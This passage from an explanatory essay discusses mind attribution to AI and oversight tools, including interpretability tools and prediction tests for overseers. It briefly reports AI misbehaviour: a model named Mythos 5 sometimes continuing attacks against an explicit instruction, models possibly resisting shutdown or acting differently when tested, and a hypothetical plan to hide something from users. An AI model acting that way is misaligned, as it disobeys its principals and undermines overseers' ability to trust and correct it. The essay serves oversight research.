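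A frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down has contradictory instructions. If it sometimes keeps solving problems, researchers may report that it resists being shut down. A model that has to recommend one dessert, and then receives evidence that another is better, might behave just as inconsistently without alarming anyone.

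These criticisms are fair, and they describe how experts can make the same mistake as the shop's staff. But they concern how researchers have gathered evidence, and better experiments can answer them. The AISI replay did much of what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. It began with a real incident instead of an invented story, changed one set of facts while keeping the rest the same, and reported how often each result occurred. However, it still relies on the models' written reasoning, which Summerfield and colleagues call suggestive but warn against taking literally.

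Summerfield and colleagues also consider the reply that a model can scheme while following instructions, so the two aren't alternatives. They answer that a model which only follows instructions is much less worrying, because people can tell it what to do. The replay gives some reason to doubt their answer. Mythos 5 was carrying out a task that people had given it, and it sometimes kept attacking despite an explicit instruction not to. However, that instruction was in the model's summary of its own work, and a model might obey the same words more reliably if they came from its user.

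Another reply is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should count even weak evidence as a sign of it. Summerfield and colleagues object that the stakes should not affect how people judge the evidence. They are right, but the stakes should affect what people do about it. Suppose that cutting an AI agent off from the internet costs a company £10,000, and that an attack on outsiders would cost £1 million. If p is the probability of an attack, the company should cut the agent off when

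> p × £1,000,000 > £10,000, that is, when p > 1%

An operator can therefore have good reason to prevent an attack she thinks is very unlikely, without persuading herself that the agent is plotting anything. But if the precaution cost £500,000, a vague suspicion would not justify it.

### What could help overseers

The experiments with R5, Neo and the video about language models give little reason to expect that explaining how a system works will make people see less of a mind in it. An explanation could still improve oversight. The video, for example, made people warier of contradictory answers without clearly changing what they thought of the model's mind. Designers should therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps people find and fix more faults.

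Explanations also help only people who read them. In another part of her work, with 393 and 492 participants, Hüholt let people choose whether to see an explanation of an AI system's decision. Most chose to see it, but those who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to, particularly if the AI had decided differently from them. Such disagreement is often the first sign that the person or the system has made a mistake, so it is a bad time to skip the explanation. An operator could require staff to open the explanation before they overrule the system or accept its decision.

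The wording of an interface is easy to change. If a refund chatbot writes "I've thought carefully about your request", the staff have nothing to check. If the log instead showed "Purchase date: 4 March. Limit: 30 days", anyone who compared it with the receipt would find the fault in a minute. The date in the log would have to come from the data the program used, because a line the chatbot wrote after refusing might not match what had led to the refusal.

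Mental words needn't disappear altogether. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) argue in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that comparing language models with people has been useful, but that researchers now rely on the comparison too much. To measure this reliance, they used a program to check whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about an AI system better than "it". Among summaries of papers about language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Because the program measures only wording, it can't distinguish researchers who believe that a model understands from those who are using shorthand.

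A more direct remedy is to test whether overseers can predict the system. Before the staff take charge of the refund chatbot, the shop could show them 40 new requests and ask what the chatbot will do with each. Some should be pairs that differ in one detail, such as the date. A person who thinks the chatbot is stingy and a person who knows about the dates will give different answers, and the shop can check which are right. It should also compare the staff's scores with the score from always guessing the most common outcome. If the chatbot grants 90% of requests, a person who understands nothing about it can score 90% that way.

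Such a test would catch both errors because it checks an overseer's predictions, whether they are based on the system's goals or its code. But the system may behave differently in situations the test leaves out, or when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators of AI agents also have far more to read than 40 requests. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

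### Tools that put a model's activity into words

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, are developing tools that could explain a model's behaviour without relying on what it writes about itself. Anthropic has trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about their own activations, the numbers a model computes while it runs. An overseer could then ask about the activations behind an answer instead of trying to read millions of numbers.

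But the tool's answer may be a sentence such as "the model is planning to hide this from the user". Although based on the mechanism, this is a reason explanation, and the overseer still doesn't know which computations led to the behaviour. A language model also writes the sentence, and it may mention plans and wishes because the human writing it learned from is full of them. Anthropic announced a related method under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and a reader could take the word "thoughts" for a finding. In Ibrahim and Cheng's data on language research, interpretability was among the topics with the most anthropomorphic wording.

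Evaluators can test these sentences like other claims about intentions. If the tool reports a plan to hide something, they can suppress the activity it described and see whether the model becomes more open. They can also check whether such reports come before concealment more often than before honest answers. If neither is true, the sentence was not a good explanation, however plausible it sounded. Until a tool has passed tests like these, an overseer should treat its output as a lead to follow.

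### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers part of this for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those companies use to select job applicants or assess credit. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities, limitations and arrangements for human oversight.

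Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

Under the Act as adopted, both articles would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so they may have changed.

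Neither article mentions mind attribution, and a refund chatbot would probably not count as high-risk. But the duty to enable people to interpret output correctly applies to both kinds of misreading. A recruiter who thinks a screening program "didn't like" an applicant has misinterpreted its output if the program misread a date on her CV. An engineer who dismisses a run of similar rejections as a glitch has also misinterpreted the output if the program has learned to favour a certain kind of applicant. The articles don't specify how a provider should show that overseers can tell these cases apart. One way would be to test whether overseers can predict the program's output for pairs of applications that differ in one detail.
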